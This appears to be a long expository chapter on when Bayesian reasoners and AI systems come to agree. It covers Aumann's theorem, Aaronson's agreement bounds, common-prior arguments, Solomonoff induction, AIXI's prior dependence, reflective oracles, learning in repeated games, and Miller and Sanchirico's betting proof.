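| Different priors | Blackwell and Dubins: their forecasts merge in the long run, given absolute continuity | Neither theorem applies |

Two Bayesians with the same prior and the same data agree by Bayes' rule alone because, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) notes, the rule determines the posterior from these. Two AI systems trained by different developers on different corpora seem to differ in both prior and data.

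### A conversation about nine lockers

Something is common knowledge between Alice and Bob if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Aumann's theorem is that if they have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that Alice gives some event probability q_A and Bob gives it q_B, then q_A = q_B.

Suppose a parcel is in one of nine lockers, all equally likely. Lockers 3 and 4 are damp, and Alice and Bob want to know the probability that the parcel is in a damp one. Alice has learned which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 it is in. Bob has learned which of the groups 1–4, 5–8 and 9 it is in. Each knows the other's three groups, but not which one the other has learned. The parcel is in locker 1, so Alice's probability is 1/3 and Bob's is 2/4, or 1/2. They announce their probabilities in turn.

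| Announcement | Lockers it rules out |
|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where Alice would have said 0 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where Bob would have said 0 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 4, where Alice would now have said 1 |
| Bob: 1/3 | None |

Before either spoke, each knew the other's number. Alice knew that the parcel was in lockers 1–3, so Bob's group had to be 1–4. Bob knew that Alice's group was 1–3 or 4–6, and either would lead her to say 1/3. They could still disagree because their numbers were not common knowledge. Bob thought the parcel might be in locker 4. If it were, Alice would have thought it might be in 5 or 6, where Bob's answer would have been 0. When Alice heard Bob's 1/2 and did not change her number, Bob learned that the parcel was not in locker 4.

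*Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) gives the usual formal definition of common knowledge. An event is self-evident if both agents know it whenever it happens, and a fact is common knowledge if a self-evident event that implies it has happened. At the start, the only self-evident event is that the parcel is in one of the nine lockers. By the end, "the parcel is in 1, 2 or 3" is also self-evident.

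Aumann's theorem is proved by averaging. If the two probabilities are common knowledge, some self-evident event M implies that Alice's is q_A and Bob's is q_B. M consists of whole groups of Alice's, and her probability is q_A in each, so the probability of the event given M, which is an average over those groups, is also q_A. The same argument with Bob's groups gives q_B. A common prior gives only one probability for the event given M, so q_A = q_B. If the priors differ, the two averages are taken under different measures and need not be equal.

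In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved that, with finitely many states, people who take turns announcing their posteriors always end up agreeing. They also noted that people can agree without pooling all their information. In a simple case equivalent to one in *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), Alice sees one fair coin toss, Bob sees another, and each states the probability that the two match. Both say 1/2, so they agree at once and announcing more posteriors would tell them nothing new, although showing each other the coins would settle the question.

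*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) considers agents who take turns naming the action they expect to be best. The payoff guaranteed by their agreement can shrink exponentially as the problem requires more communication. Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025), in *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, found a better result for long chains of learners who each see some of the evidence and pass on only a prediction. If every piece of evidence comes up many times along the chain, the last learner predicts nearly as well as the best linear model with access to all the evidence.

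### How long agreement takes

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), suspected that honest people disagree because the conversation Aumann's theorem requires would be absurdly long. He found that it need not be. Suppose Alice and Bob are estimating a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of some event. If they have a common prior and announce their expectations in turn, then after at most

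1/(δε²)

messages their expectations will differ by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. To agree within 0.1 with probability 90%, they need at most 1,000 messages. To agree within a quarter with probability 75%, they need at most 64. The bound does not depend on how much either of them knows.

The proof tracks the average, over the prior, of the square of each agent's expectation. After Alice announces her expectation, Bob bases his new one on both her announcement and his own evidence, so the average square of his expectation exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared gap between the two. If the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, the increase is more than δε². The average square cannot exceed 1, so such a gap can occur after at most 1/(δε²) messages.

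Agents can reach agreement using short messages. Aaronson showed that the number of messages stays of the same order if they report only whether their estimates are high, medium or low compared with what an outsider who had heard the whole conversation would expect. Computation is a bigger obstacle. Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that quantity is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. He accepts that the procedure is not practical.

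The probability 1 − δ is calculated under the shared prior, so the result has the same limitation as Doob's and Blackwell and Dubins's. Alice and Bob both expect to agree, but Aaronson says it is hard to prove anything if their shared prior doesn't match the world, because the true state may be one that both consider vanishingly unlikely.

Aaronson also points out that when a Bayesian tells her estimate to another Bayesian with the same prior, she should expect him, on average, to adopt it. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she should not expect him to move only part of the way. People rarely enter an argument expecting this, so either they do not reason as Bayesians or they do not think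 they have the same prior.

### Where a common prior would come from

Savage's theory allows a rational person to have any prior, so a common prior is an extra assumption. The economist Stephen Morris reviewed the arguments for it in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995). Economists accept that people have different tastes without asking for a justification, and Morris did not find that rationality alone requires treating prior beliefs differently.

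One reply is to ask what made the priors differ. Aaronson notes that any cause someone names, such as a career, a school or a group of friends, took effect at some time, and that the two people had the same prior before then. Their apparently different priors would then be posteriors from one prior and different experiences. He follows the argument back to differences in DNA at conception, and asks how confident people should be in an opinion if they know that different genes would have given them the opposite one.

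Suppose Alice's prior gives a dry summer a probability of 0.7 and Bob's gives it 0.3, and a coin toss before they were born decided who would get which. If Alice thinks the toss had nothing to do with the weather, she has no more reason to trust 0.7 than 0.3. *Why Common Priors* (2001), by the economist Robin Hanson, proves more generally that if two Bayesians believe the process that produced their priors was just as likely to have given each of them the other's prior, their priors must be the same.

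The published version, *Uncommon priors require origin disputes* (Hanson, 2006), gives agents "pre-priors", which are beliefs about how everyone's priors came about. Each agent's prior must be consistent with their pre-prior. If Alice's and Bob's priors differ, Alice must believe that she would have had a different prior only if the chances of a dry summer had been different, and that variations in Bob's prior are unrelated to those chances. Bob must believe the reverse. They can therefore keep their different priors only if they also disagree about where those priors came from.

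The argument depends on the consistency requirement. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes this requirement as treating the details of one's own creation like evidence to update on, and calls the argument "not clearly right". Alice can reply that she has to use the beliefs she has to judge the process that made her, and that no one can justify a starting point without already having one. If she gives up the requirement, she can keep her 0.7 and admit that the coin toss was arbitrary.

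We know more about where an AI system's opinions come from than where a person's do. Developers set a language model's parameters at random and then train it on a corpus they chose. Whether two models share a prior depends on which state we count as the prior. If it is the state before training, two models with the same design come close to Aumann's case of a shared prior and different data. If it is the trained model at the start of a conversation, their priors differ. Hanson's argument favours the state before training. Two systems that accepted his argument would treat any difference due to their random initial parameters as they would the coin toss, and each would defend its own opinion only where it had reason to think its corpus was better evidence.

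That would still not be enough for Aumann's theorem, which also requires each agent to know what the other would have learned in every possible state. Alice could interpret Bob's 1/2 only because she knew how his groups divided the lockers. Likewise, a model would have to know what the other model would believe after training on each corpus it might have been given.

### What can stand in for a common prior

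Some work relaxes the requirement of common knowledge. Pacuit and Yang describe a theorem by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, refined by Zvika Neeman, about agents who are only fairly sure of each other's opinions. If both agents assign probability at least p to the two posteriors being what they are, assign probability at least p to both of them believing this, and so on, then the posteriors differ by at most 1 − p. With p = 0.95, the gap is at most 0.05. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) proves similar bounds that also cover conversations over a noisy channel. Both results make Aumann's theorem more robust, but they still assume a shared prior, so they do not extend it to models with different priors.

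Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, do without the common prior. Their opening example shows that a common prior is not enough for agreement. Alice and Bob are both certain that a machine is in state d, but it is in state b. Alice learns that the state is b or c and becomes certain of b. Bob learns that it is a, b or c and becomes certain of c. Each is certain of the other's view, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on, yet they disagree. Their shared prior gave probability zero to what they each learned, so it did not determine what they should believe afterward.

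Yang and Brandenburger replace the common prior with local consistency, the condition that two agents with the same information form the same probabilities. They also require each agent to be certain of its own opinions and to treat anything it is certain of as part of its information. Under these conditions, opinions that are common certainty must be equal. Local consistency is easy to test on two language models by giving both the same text and comparing their forecasts of what comes next. If the forecasts differ, the condition fails for that text. Models trained separately need not meet this condition.

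Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors*, ask when a group's current opinions could have come from a single prior updated on different evidence. In their example, three agents try to identify a metal, and each has ruled out some of the possibilities.

| Agent | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| 1 | Platinum 0.2, aluminium 0.5, iron 0.3 |
| 2 | Iron 0.2, copper 0.5, bismuth 0.3 |
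| 3 | Bismuth 0.2, gold 0.5, platinum 0.3 |

Any two of them could have started from the same prior, since each pair has only one metal in common. But a prior that fits all three would have to make iron more probable than platinum, bismuth more probable than iron, and platinum more probable than bismuth, which is impossible. So checking a group's members two at a time may not be enough to show that they could all share a prior. Biesel and colleagues use a topological test for holes in the pattern of overlaps to determine exactly when it is enough. Here there is a hole because each pair shares a metal but no metal is shared by all three. If every agent still allows some common possibility, checking the pairs is sufficient.

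Two models that rule nothing out have no such gap, but they must meet a stricter condition to share a prior in this sense. If the possibilities are all the texts that might come next, and both models give every text some probability, they have every possibility in common, so their probabilities must be identical.

Another approach is to have the agents construct a common prior by talking. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proves that two agents with different priors can do this and then reach approximate agreement, after a number of messages of order

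D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states. In Nayebi's construction, each message narrows down what the agents consider possible, until their information is so detailed that some common prior must fit both sets of opinions. The term D makes the guarantee useless for most real questions. A situation that takes 50 yes-or-no facts to describe has about 10¹⁵ states. Nayebi also keeps the assumption that agents know how each other's information divides up the states, which two separately trained models would have no obvious way to satisfy.

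Models may also agree without talking if their data are similar enough. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, consider two models trained independently on samples from the same distribution. For any two models that predict a number, the average squared difference between their predictions is

2 × (error of one + error of the other − 2 × error of their average),

where each error is a mean squared error. If averaging the models would hardly improve on them, they must already be close, even if both are inaccurate.

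Eaton and colleagues apply this to stacking, which combines several simpler models into one. The expected disagreement between two stacks of k models is at most four times the improvement from doubling k. For example, if doubling k would cut the error from 0.110 to 0.105, the average squared difference is at most 0.02, a typical gap of at most about 0.14. They prove similar results for other methods, including a form of neural network training. The guarantee assumes a common data distribution instead of a common prior, so it covers two models trained on different samples of the same corpus, but not models trained on different kinds of corpora.

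### Agreement from a record of accuracy

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) requires calibration instead of a prior and Bayesian updating. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the things it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. In the paper's setting, a doctor and a predictive model discuss a new case each day, exchange predictions in turn until they are close, and then learn the outcome. Each must be calibrated both overall and on the days when the other has just made a particular prediction. Collina and colleagues call this conversation calibration.

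Suppose that on the days when the doctor says 0.4 and the model replies 0.7, 70% of the patients turn out to have the disease. On those days the model's average squared error is 0.21 and the doctor's is 0.30, a difference equal to the square of the gap between 0.4 and 0.7. Every round with a large gap therefore reduces the error noticeably, and because the error cannot fall below zero, the gaps cannot stay large for long. Over a long enough series of days, the two agree within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of them. This matches Aaronson's bound, which follows as a special case because a Bayesian with a correct prior is conversation calibrated. If they only need to agree on what to do, to within ε in expected payoff, they need at most 1/(εδ) rounds. With ε and δ both 0.1, that is 100 rounds instead of 1,000.

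Their later work on collaborative prediction gives a condition under which the conversation also pools what the two sides know. The condition is that whenever a predictor with both sides' evidence could beat a constant guess, at least one side can too, perhaps only slightly, using its own evidence. The two coins fail this condition because neither toss alone helps predict whether they match.

Two separately trained models could meet the calibration requirement, because Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that makes any predictive model approximately conversation calibrated with any partner. But the algorithm needs a long series of questions whose answers become known soon after the predictions, which medical diagnosis and weather forecasting can provide. It therefore doesn't work for a question that will come up only once, such as who would win a particular war.

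These protocols also assume that both sides report what they really believe. Two rivals who each gain by seeming more confident than they are would violate this assumption, even if their private forecasts were accurate. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) describes these protocols as being for cooperative agents, and studies conversations between agents with different goals.

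## 1978–2025: Whether any prior is wide enough, above all for predicting other reasoners

Many of the failures described so far occurred because the reasoners' priors gave too little weight to the truth, or none. A prior that left nothing out would seem to avoid this problem. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives some weight to every process a computer can simulate, and in 1978 he proved that its total forecasting error is finite whenever one of those processes generates the data. This is the strongest case for expecting capable reasoners to converge, but it is weaker when the world contains a second reasoner of the same kind.

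### A prior over all programs

A universal computer is a machine that can run any program. Suppose we feed one an endless string of random bits, each decided by a fair coin toss, and let it treat them as a program. Most such programs print nothing useful, but some print a sequence of 0s and 1s. Solomonoff's prior probability for a run of data x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. A program p with a length of |p| bits turns up with probability 2^(−|p|), so

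M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum covers every program whose output begins with x, each cut off at the bit that completes x. Some programs print part of a sequence and then compute for ever without printing more. The probabilities of a 0 and a 1 therefore add up to less than one, and Solomonoff rescaled them before using them as forecasts.

A 10-bit program contributes about a thousandth to the sum and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so the prior gives more weight to simple explanations. Leike (2016) points out in the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the prior also never discards an explanation that fits the data.

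Now suppose the data come from a process μ, such as a coin with bias 0.65, and that the shortest program that simulates μ has K bits. With probability 2^(−K) the random bits begin with exactly that program, and the bits after it then supply the chance events in the simulation. So for every run of data x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) μ(x).

Mathematicians call this property dominance. It gives M a grain of truth of size at least 2^(−K), so μ never assigns the data more than 2^K times the probability that M does, however long the run. The inequality extends to events that depend on the whole infinite sequence, so μ is absolutely continuous with respect to M. Leike concludes from Blackwell and Dubins's theorem that M merges strongly with every computable process, almost surely under that process. The sceptic with the smooth prior curve always stayed at distance 1 from a coin with bias exactly 0.65, but M's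 distance from that coin goes to zero.

Dominance also limits the number of mistakes M makes on a sequence with no chance in it, such as the binary digits of π. Whenever M gives the wrong digit the higher probability, the probability it gives the true sequence falls by at least half. That probability can never fall below 2^(−K), so M makes at most K mistakes in the whole infinite sequence.

If the process is partly random, even a perfect forecaster makes mistakes, so Solomonoff measured the gap between M's forecast and the true probability. Since μ never predicts better than M by more than a factor of 2^K, the KL divergence between them is at most K ln 2 over a run of any length. It is also the sum of the expected divergences of the successive forecasts. For a single bit, the squared gap between two probabilities is at most half the KL divergence, by a result known as Pinsker's inequality.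 Therefore

expected sum of (forecast − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.347 K.

In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff restates this 1978 theorem and stresses that the total does not depend on how many bits the reasoner forecasts.

### Two agents with different machines

Two agents may define their priors with different universal machines, much as two programmers may use different languages. Each machine can run the other's programs if they are preceded by an interpreter. The shortest programs for a process on the two machines therefore differ in length by at most the length of an interpreter, so each prior dominates the other. In any computable world, both agents' forecasts approach the truth, and therefore each other, even without a common prior or an agreed list of hypotheses.

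How much data they need depends on K. The table shows how much a longer program raises the bound on an agent's total squared error, and how many forecasts with a constant error would add up to that increase.

| Extra program length | Added to the bound | Forecasts off by 0.1 | Forecasts off by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 35 | 3,470 | 385 |
| 1,000 bits | 347 | 34,700 | 3,850 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 347,000 | 34.7 million | 3.85 million |

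A thousand bits is 125 characters of ordinary text, or about two lines of program code. If two agents' shortest programs for the true process differ by that much, the theorem's upper limit on the number of forecasts off by 0.1 is 34,700 higher for the agent with the longer program, though that agent may do much better. But Leike notes that this constant can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for every machine.

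On a simple problem, a narrow prior can have a much better guarantee than Solomonoff's. If a reasoner starts with a uniform prior and watches a coin with bias 0.65, its expected total squared error after a million tosses is about 2.8. That total grows without limit, but so slowly that it would take about 10⁶⁷ tosses to reach 35, Solomonoff's upper bound if the shortest program for the coin has 100 bits.

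Solomonoff accepts that K depends strongly on the machine and treats the choice of machine as a way to include background knowledge. A researcher who gives useful concepts short definitions in the machine's language shortens the program for the truth and so reduces the error. The choice of machine therefore acts as a prior, and two agents' choices can differ as much as the curves chosen by the sceptic and the optimist. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that some machines outside the usual universal class also produce priors with the same guarantees, so the guarantees allow an even wider choice of machine.

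The bound also depends on the subject. Solomonoff imagines a system that has learned to answer algebra questions accurately and is then asked about linguistics. A process that can answer both kinds of question has a much longer program, so K rises and the bound allows many new errors.

The theorem also does not limit how late an error can come. A very short program prints 10¹⁰⁰ zeros and then a 1, so a reasoner who uses M must still give a 1 a noticeable probability after seeing 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Leike gives the general result that M's confidence in the next digit of a computable sequence approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

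### What even a universal prior leaves out

No computer can calculate M, or any other forecaster that succeeds on every computable sequence. For any forecaster, there is a sequence whose next bit is always the one the forecaster thinks less likely, so apart from ties, its best guess is wrong every time. If a program can calculate the forecasts, a slightly longer program can print the sequence. Every computable forecaster therefore fails on some computable sequence. M succeeds on all of them, so it cannot be computable.

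Solomonoff recommends approximating the sum with the highest-weighted programs one can find in the time available. Leike describes a computable alternative, the speed prior, which also penalises slow programs. Its short-term forecasts become accurate at almost all times if a program can estimate the true process in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. The sequence that defeats the speed prior must take longer than polynomial time to calculate.

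M itself does not cover every world. There are only countably many programs but uncountably many possible biases for a coin, so most biases have digits that no program can print. Leike shows that M gives probability zero to a long-run share of heads exactly equal to such a bias. M therefore never merges strongly with the coin, although its short-term forecasts become accurate at almost all times. The sceptic's smooth curve gives every countable set of biases probability zero, so the sceptic is certain that the coin's bias is one no program can print.

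Even if the only possible worlds are coins, no prior is wide enough to merge strongly with the truth in all of them. Different long-run shares of heads are mutually exclusive, and a reasoner can give positive probability to at most countably many mutually exclusive events.

### Agents that choose what they see

An agent's actions determine some of the data it sees. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that holds a universal prior over computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts a conjecture that AIXI would end up acting optimally in every computable environment. The conjecture is false, because the outcome depends on which universal prior the agent has.

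In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter constructed universal priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically. One kind, the dogmatic prior, works roughly like this. Suppose an agent chooses each day between two doors, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The left door always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent's prior gives some weight to every computable environment, but 99% to environments in which opening the right door brings zero reward for ever. The agent therefore values the right door at 0.01 at most and never opens it. Opening the left door gives it no evidence about the right one, so the 99% never changes.

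A second agent might be just as sure that the right-hand door gives a reward of 0.4, so it will also keep choosing the left-hand door. The two agents will agree about every reward they receive, but they will never settle their disagreement about the right-hand door because neither opens it. The shopkeeper who never charged more than £10 was stuck in the same way, but the shopkeeper's model was false, whereas these two agents have given weight to the truth, whatever it is.

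Leike and Hutter also showed that a measure of machine intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter depends on the choice of prior. The measure scores an agent by its rewards across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses a different universal prior from AIXI's own, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitable universal prior.

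### A world with another learner in it

Solomonoff's theorem covers worlds that a program can simulate. It does not generally cover a world that contains a second Solomonoff reasoner, because no program can calculate that reasoner's forecasts. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, which is impossible for both of two agents when each is part of the other's environment.

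This problem had already come up in game theory, in a theorem that Kalai and Lehrer published in 1993. In the theorem, players repeat the same game forever, and each knows their own payoffs and sees everyone's moves. Each has a prior over the others' strategies, where a strategy gives a move, or a probability for each move, after every possible history. Players always choose what is best given their beliefs.

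Kalai and Lehrer assumed that the actual distribution of play is absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs about it. This holds if each prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, each player's forecasts of the whole future then merge with the truth, almost surely under the actual distribution of play. Because the players are making best replies to nearly correct forecasts, they come close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. For every ε above zero, there is a time after which play is within ε of what would happen under strategies in which nobody could gain more than ε by such a change.

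*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) retells one of Kalai and Lehrer's examples, in which the assumption holds. In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. Each player's prior gives some weight to every round, and to there being no such round.

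The best reply to such a belief is a strategy of the same kind, because cooperating again is pointless once someone has defected, and before that the only question is when to defect. So each player uses a strategy that the other considered possible. They come to predict each other, and they either cooperate for ever or, from some round on, defect for ever.

The example fails if the players also consider it possible that the other is playing tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Leike and colleagues point out that the best reply to the players' beliefs is then no longer among the strategies they consider.

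### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins the round if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities.

Suppose they repeat the game and care mainly about the current round. If Alice thinks Bob is even slightly more likely to show heads than tails, her best move is to show heads for certain. If Bob has learned to predict her, he will then beat her every time. The same is true of Bob, and they cannot both win every round. So they cannot both learn to predict each other and act on what they have learned, unless each is indifferent between heads and tails.

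In 1997 the economist John Nachbar proved an impossibility theorem based on this conflict. As Wyeth and colleagues present it, the theorem shows that in a family of repeated games that includes matching pennies, no set of strategies can have all of the following properties.

1. Learnability. Each player learns to predict an opponent who uses any strategy in the set.
2. Symmetry. The set contains simple variations on its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails exchanged.
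3. Purity. For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set also contains a predictable one, which only ever makes moves that the randomising strategy makes with more than some fixed probability.
4. Consistency. The set contains a nearly best reply to each player's beliefs.

To see why, suppose a set has all four properties. By consistency, it contains a nearly best reply for Alice. By purity, it also contains a predictable strategy s that is nearly as good, because s only makes moves that the reply makes fairly often. By symmetry, Bob could use a strategy that works out which side s would show after each history and shows the other. Alice would lose every round by playing s against this strategy. But by learnability she comes to forecast Bob's moves almost perfectly, so she could win nearly every round by matching them. So s is not a nearly best reply to her beliefs, which contradicts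 the assumption.

Beliefs wide enough for a player to learn any simple strategy tend to leave out the best replies to those beliefs. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) cites an early version of Nachbar's argument in its critique of Kalai and Lehrer's assumption.

Players can randomise if they are exactly indifferent, but Dean Foster and Peyton Young removed this way out in 2001 by adding a tiny random amount, from a continuous range, to each payoff. Suppose Alice now gets 1.0037 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. She is indifferent only if she thinks Bob will show heads with probability exactly 1/2.0037, or about 0.49908. Her forecast comes from her prior and the moves so far, and the chance that it exactly equals such an arbitrary number is zero.

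So with probability one Alice does not randomise, and by the same argument neither does Bob. Either they fail to predict each other, or at least one of them irrationally fails to exploit the other's predictable moves. Foster and Young concluded that, for almost every choice of the small changes, rational players do not learn to predict each other and do not approach an equilibrium.

### A class that contains its own best replies

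Work on programs that reason about one another produced a way round these results. If program A predicts program B by simulating it, and B predicts A in the same way, neither ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, gives every program access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs do. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, prints 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

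The programs in these questions may use the oracle themselves, which raises a version of the liar paradox. Consider a program that asks whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0 and then does the opposite. Any fixed answer is wrong, because the program always prints 0 if the oracle always answers yes, and always prints 1 if it always answers no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program is equally likely to print 1 or 0, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that there is an oracle whose answers are consistent for all programs at once. The paradoxical program behaves like Bob, who wants to do the opposite of what Alice expects, and the oracle's random answers supply the randomness of the equilibrium.

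Leike and colleagues took one such oracle and considered every environment that a program with access to it can simulate. When a program might run for ever without printing anything, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the outputs 0 or 1, so every program defines a full set of forecasts. They proved that this class contains the mixture of all its members, so the forecasts of a Bayesian whose prior covers the whole class belong to the class.

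They also proved that programs with the oracle can carry out the best strategy in any environment in the class. In matching pennies, for example, a player can ask about a program that prints 1 with probability

(1 + value of heads − value of tails) / 2,

where the values are the player's expected rewards, between 0 and 1. The player shows heads if the oracle answers that this probability is above one half, and tails otherwise. If heads and tails are equally good, the oracle's answer may be random, and so may the player's move. A Bayesian with a prior over the class therefore has a grain of truth even if the world contains other Bayesians who are just as powerful.

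Wyeth and colleagues explain why this does not contradict the impossibility results. The class lacks Nachbar's purity property because it contains a randomising strategy that, in round t, uses the oracle to do the opposite of the t-th program on a list of all programs. No predictable strategy in the class can follow it in every round. Foster and Young's argument fails because the class contains only countably many games, so payoffs cannot take arbitrary real values. The oracle's answers about programs that never finish can also be set to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

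No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers, but Leike and colleagues found a reflective oracle whose answers an endless calculation can approach. The calculation goes through a list of all possible questions. At stage k it looks for answers to the first k questions that are consistent when every program runs for only k steps, which a computer can check in a finite time. It then tries to extend these answers to stage k + 1, and changes earlier ones if no extension works. The answers converge to those of a reflective oracle, but nobody can tell at any stage how close they are.

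### What the players learn

With this class, Wyeth and colleagues satisfied Kalai and Lehrer's assumption for a wide range of strategies. They proved that in any computable repeated game with known payoffs, Bayesian players whose priors dominate the class come to play almost as they would in an approximate equilibrium, with probability 1 under the actual distribution of play. The players do not need to know that their opponents are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up randomizing, showing heads about half the time.

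If the players do not know what game they are in, a grain of truth is no longer enough. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two players with dogmatic priors play matching pennies. Alice repeats heads, heads, tails, and Bob always shows heads, so Alice wins two thirds of the rounds. Both correctly predict what they will earn by continuing this way, but each thinks that any change would almost certainly bring zero reward forever. So neither changes, even though Alice could win every round by always showing heads, and Bob could win every round by showing the opposite of Alice's pattern.

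Leike and colleagues' remedy is Thompson sampling. From time to time a player draws one hypothesis at random from their posterior and acts for a while as if it were true, so they sometimes try things that a strict maximiser would avoid. If all players do this, the probability that each is making a nearly best reply approaches one in any computable game, even if the players do not know at first that others are playing. Wyeth and colleagues gave cleaner proofs of these results, extended them to games with more than two moves, and applied the same methods to an agent uncertain about its own future strategy.

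### Why no built system qualifies

Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", though they hope that approximations will lead to practical methods. One obstacle is that all the players must use the same oracle, but there are many reflective oracles and their answers can differ. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each will swerve to the side they expect the other to choose. One consistent oracle might imply that both swerve left, and another that both swerve right. Wyeth and colleagues say the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Two AI systems from different developers have no obvious equivalent to either.

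A real system must also answer in finite time, so it could only approximate the oracle, and the theorems do not establish how well players would do with a given approximation. Any such forecaster is also a program, so another program can defeat it by running a copy and always doing whatever the copy gives the lower probability. This takes only slightly more computing power than running the forecaster itself. A rival with a copy of an AI system's parameters could do this to that system.

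Finally, the theorems describe endless games and give no rate of learning. Leike and colleagues note that players who do not know their environment typically learn only about situations that arise, and may reply badly in others. Two agents at peace could therefore predict each other's everyday behaviour without knowing what the other would do in a war. Thompson sampling encourages players to try unfamiliar actions, but an agent could learn in this way how a war would go only by fighting it. The method's guarantee also compares a player only with the best they could still do from their present position, so a player whose experiment causes a permanent loss can meet that standard by making the best of what is left.

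## 1990–2022: The dispute over what absolute continuity assumes

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem assumes that two reasoners agree on what is possible. The economists Miller and Sanchirico thought this assumption was much stronger than it sounds. In 1996 they gave a new proof that shows where the theorem's conclusion comes from, and they argued that the assumption already contains most of the agreement in that conclusion.

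### A bet that both sides expect to win

In Miller and Sanchirico's example, P is certain that a coin is fair and Q is certain that it lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε. If ε is 0.1, they can agree before each toss that P will pay Q £9 for heads and Q will pay P £11 for tails. P expects to gain 0.5 × £11 − 0.5 × £9 = £1 per toss, and Q expects to gain 0.6 × £9 − 0.4 × £11 = £1. For any other ε, payments of 1/ε − 1 for heads and 1/ε + 1 for tails give each of them the same expected gain.

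If they bet on every toss, then by the law of large numbers P is certain of winning an average of £1 a toss in the long run, and Q is certain that P will lose an average of £1 a toss. The event that P loses £1 a toss on average therefore has probability one under Q and zero under P, so Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to P.

The general proof shows that any lasting disagreement has this result.

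1. Suppose Q gives positive probability to the forecasts failing to merge. Then there is some fixed ε such that, with positive Q-probability, P and Q disagree by more than ε about some future event infinitely often.
2. Each of these events can be one that a finite number of further observations will settle, because such events approximate all the others as closely as we like.
3. Whenever P and Q disagree by more than ε about such an event, they bet on it. Say P gives it probability p and Q gives it a smaller probability q. Q pays P (2 − p − q)/(p − q) if the event happens, and P pays Q (p + q)/(p − q) if it does not. Each expects to win exactly 1, and neither can lose more than 2/ε.
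4. They wait for each bet to be settled before making the next. Each then expects to win 1 on every bet, whatever happened in the earlier ones, so the results are uncorrelated and a version of the law of large numbers applies.
5. P is certain that, if the bets never end, P will win 1 per bet on average. Q is certain that P will lose 1 per bet. The event that the bets never end and P loses 1 per bet has positive probability under Q and zero under P, which contradicts absolute continuity.

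The proof also shows how demanding the condition is. If P is certain that some statistic will converge to a particular value, Q must be too. The statistic could be the share of heads, the share of heads on prime-numbered tosses, or the average winnings from any betting scheme. Miller and Sanchirico call this "an extremely strict requirement", because two people who keep disagreeing about anything observable can always construct a statistic that separates them.

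### Positive probability for every finite history

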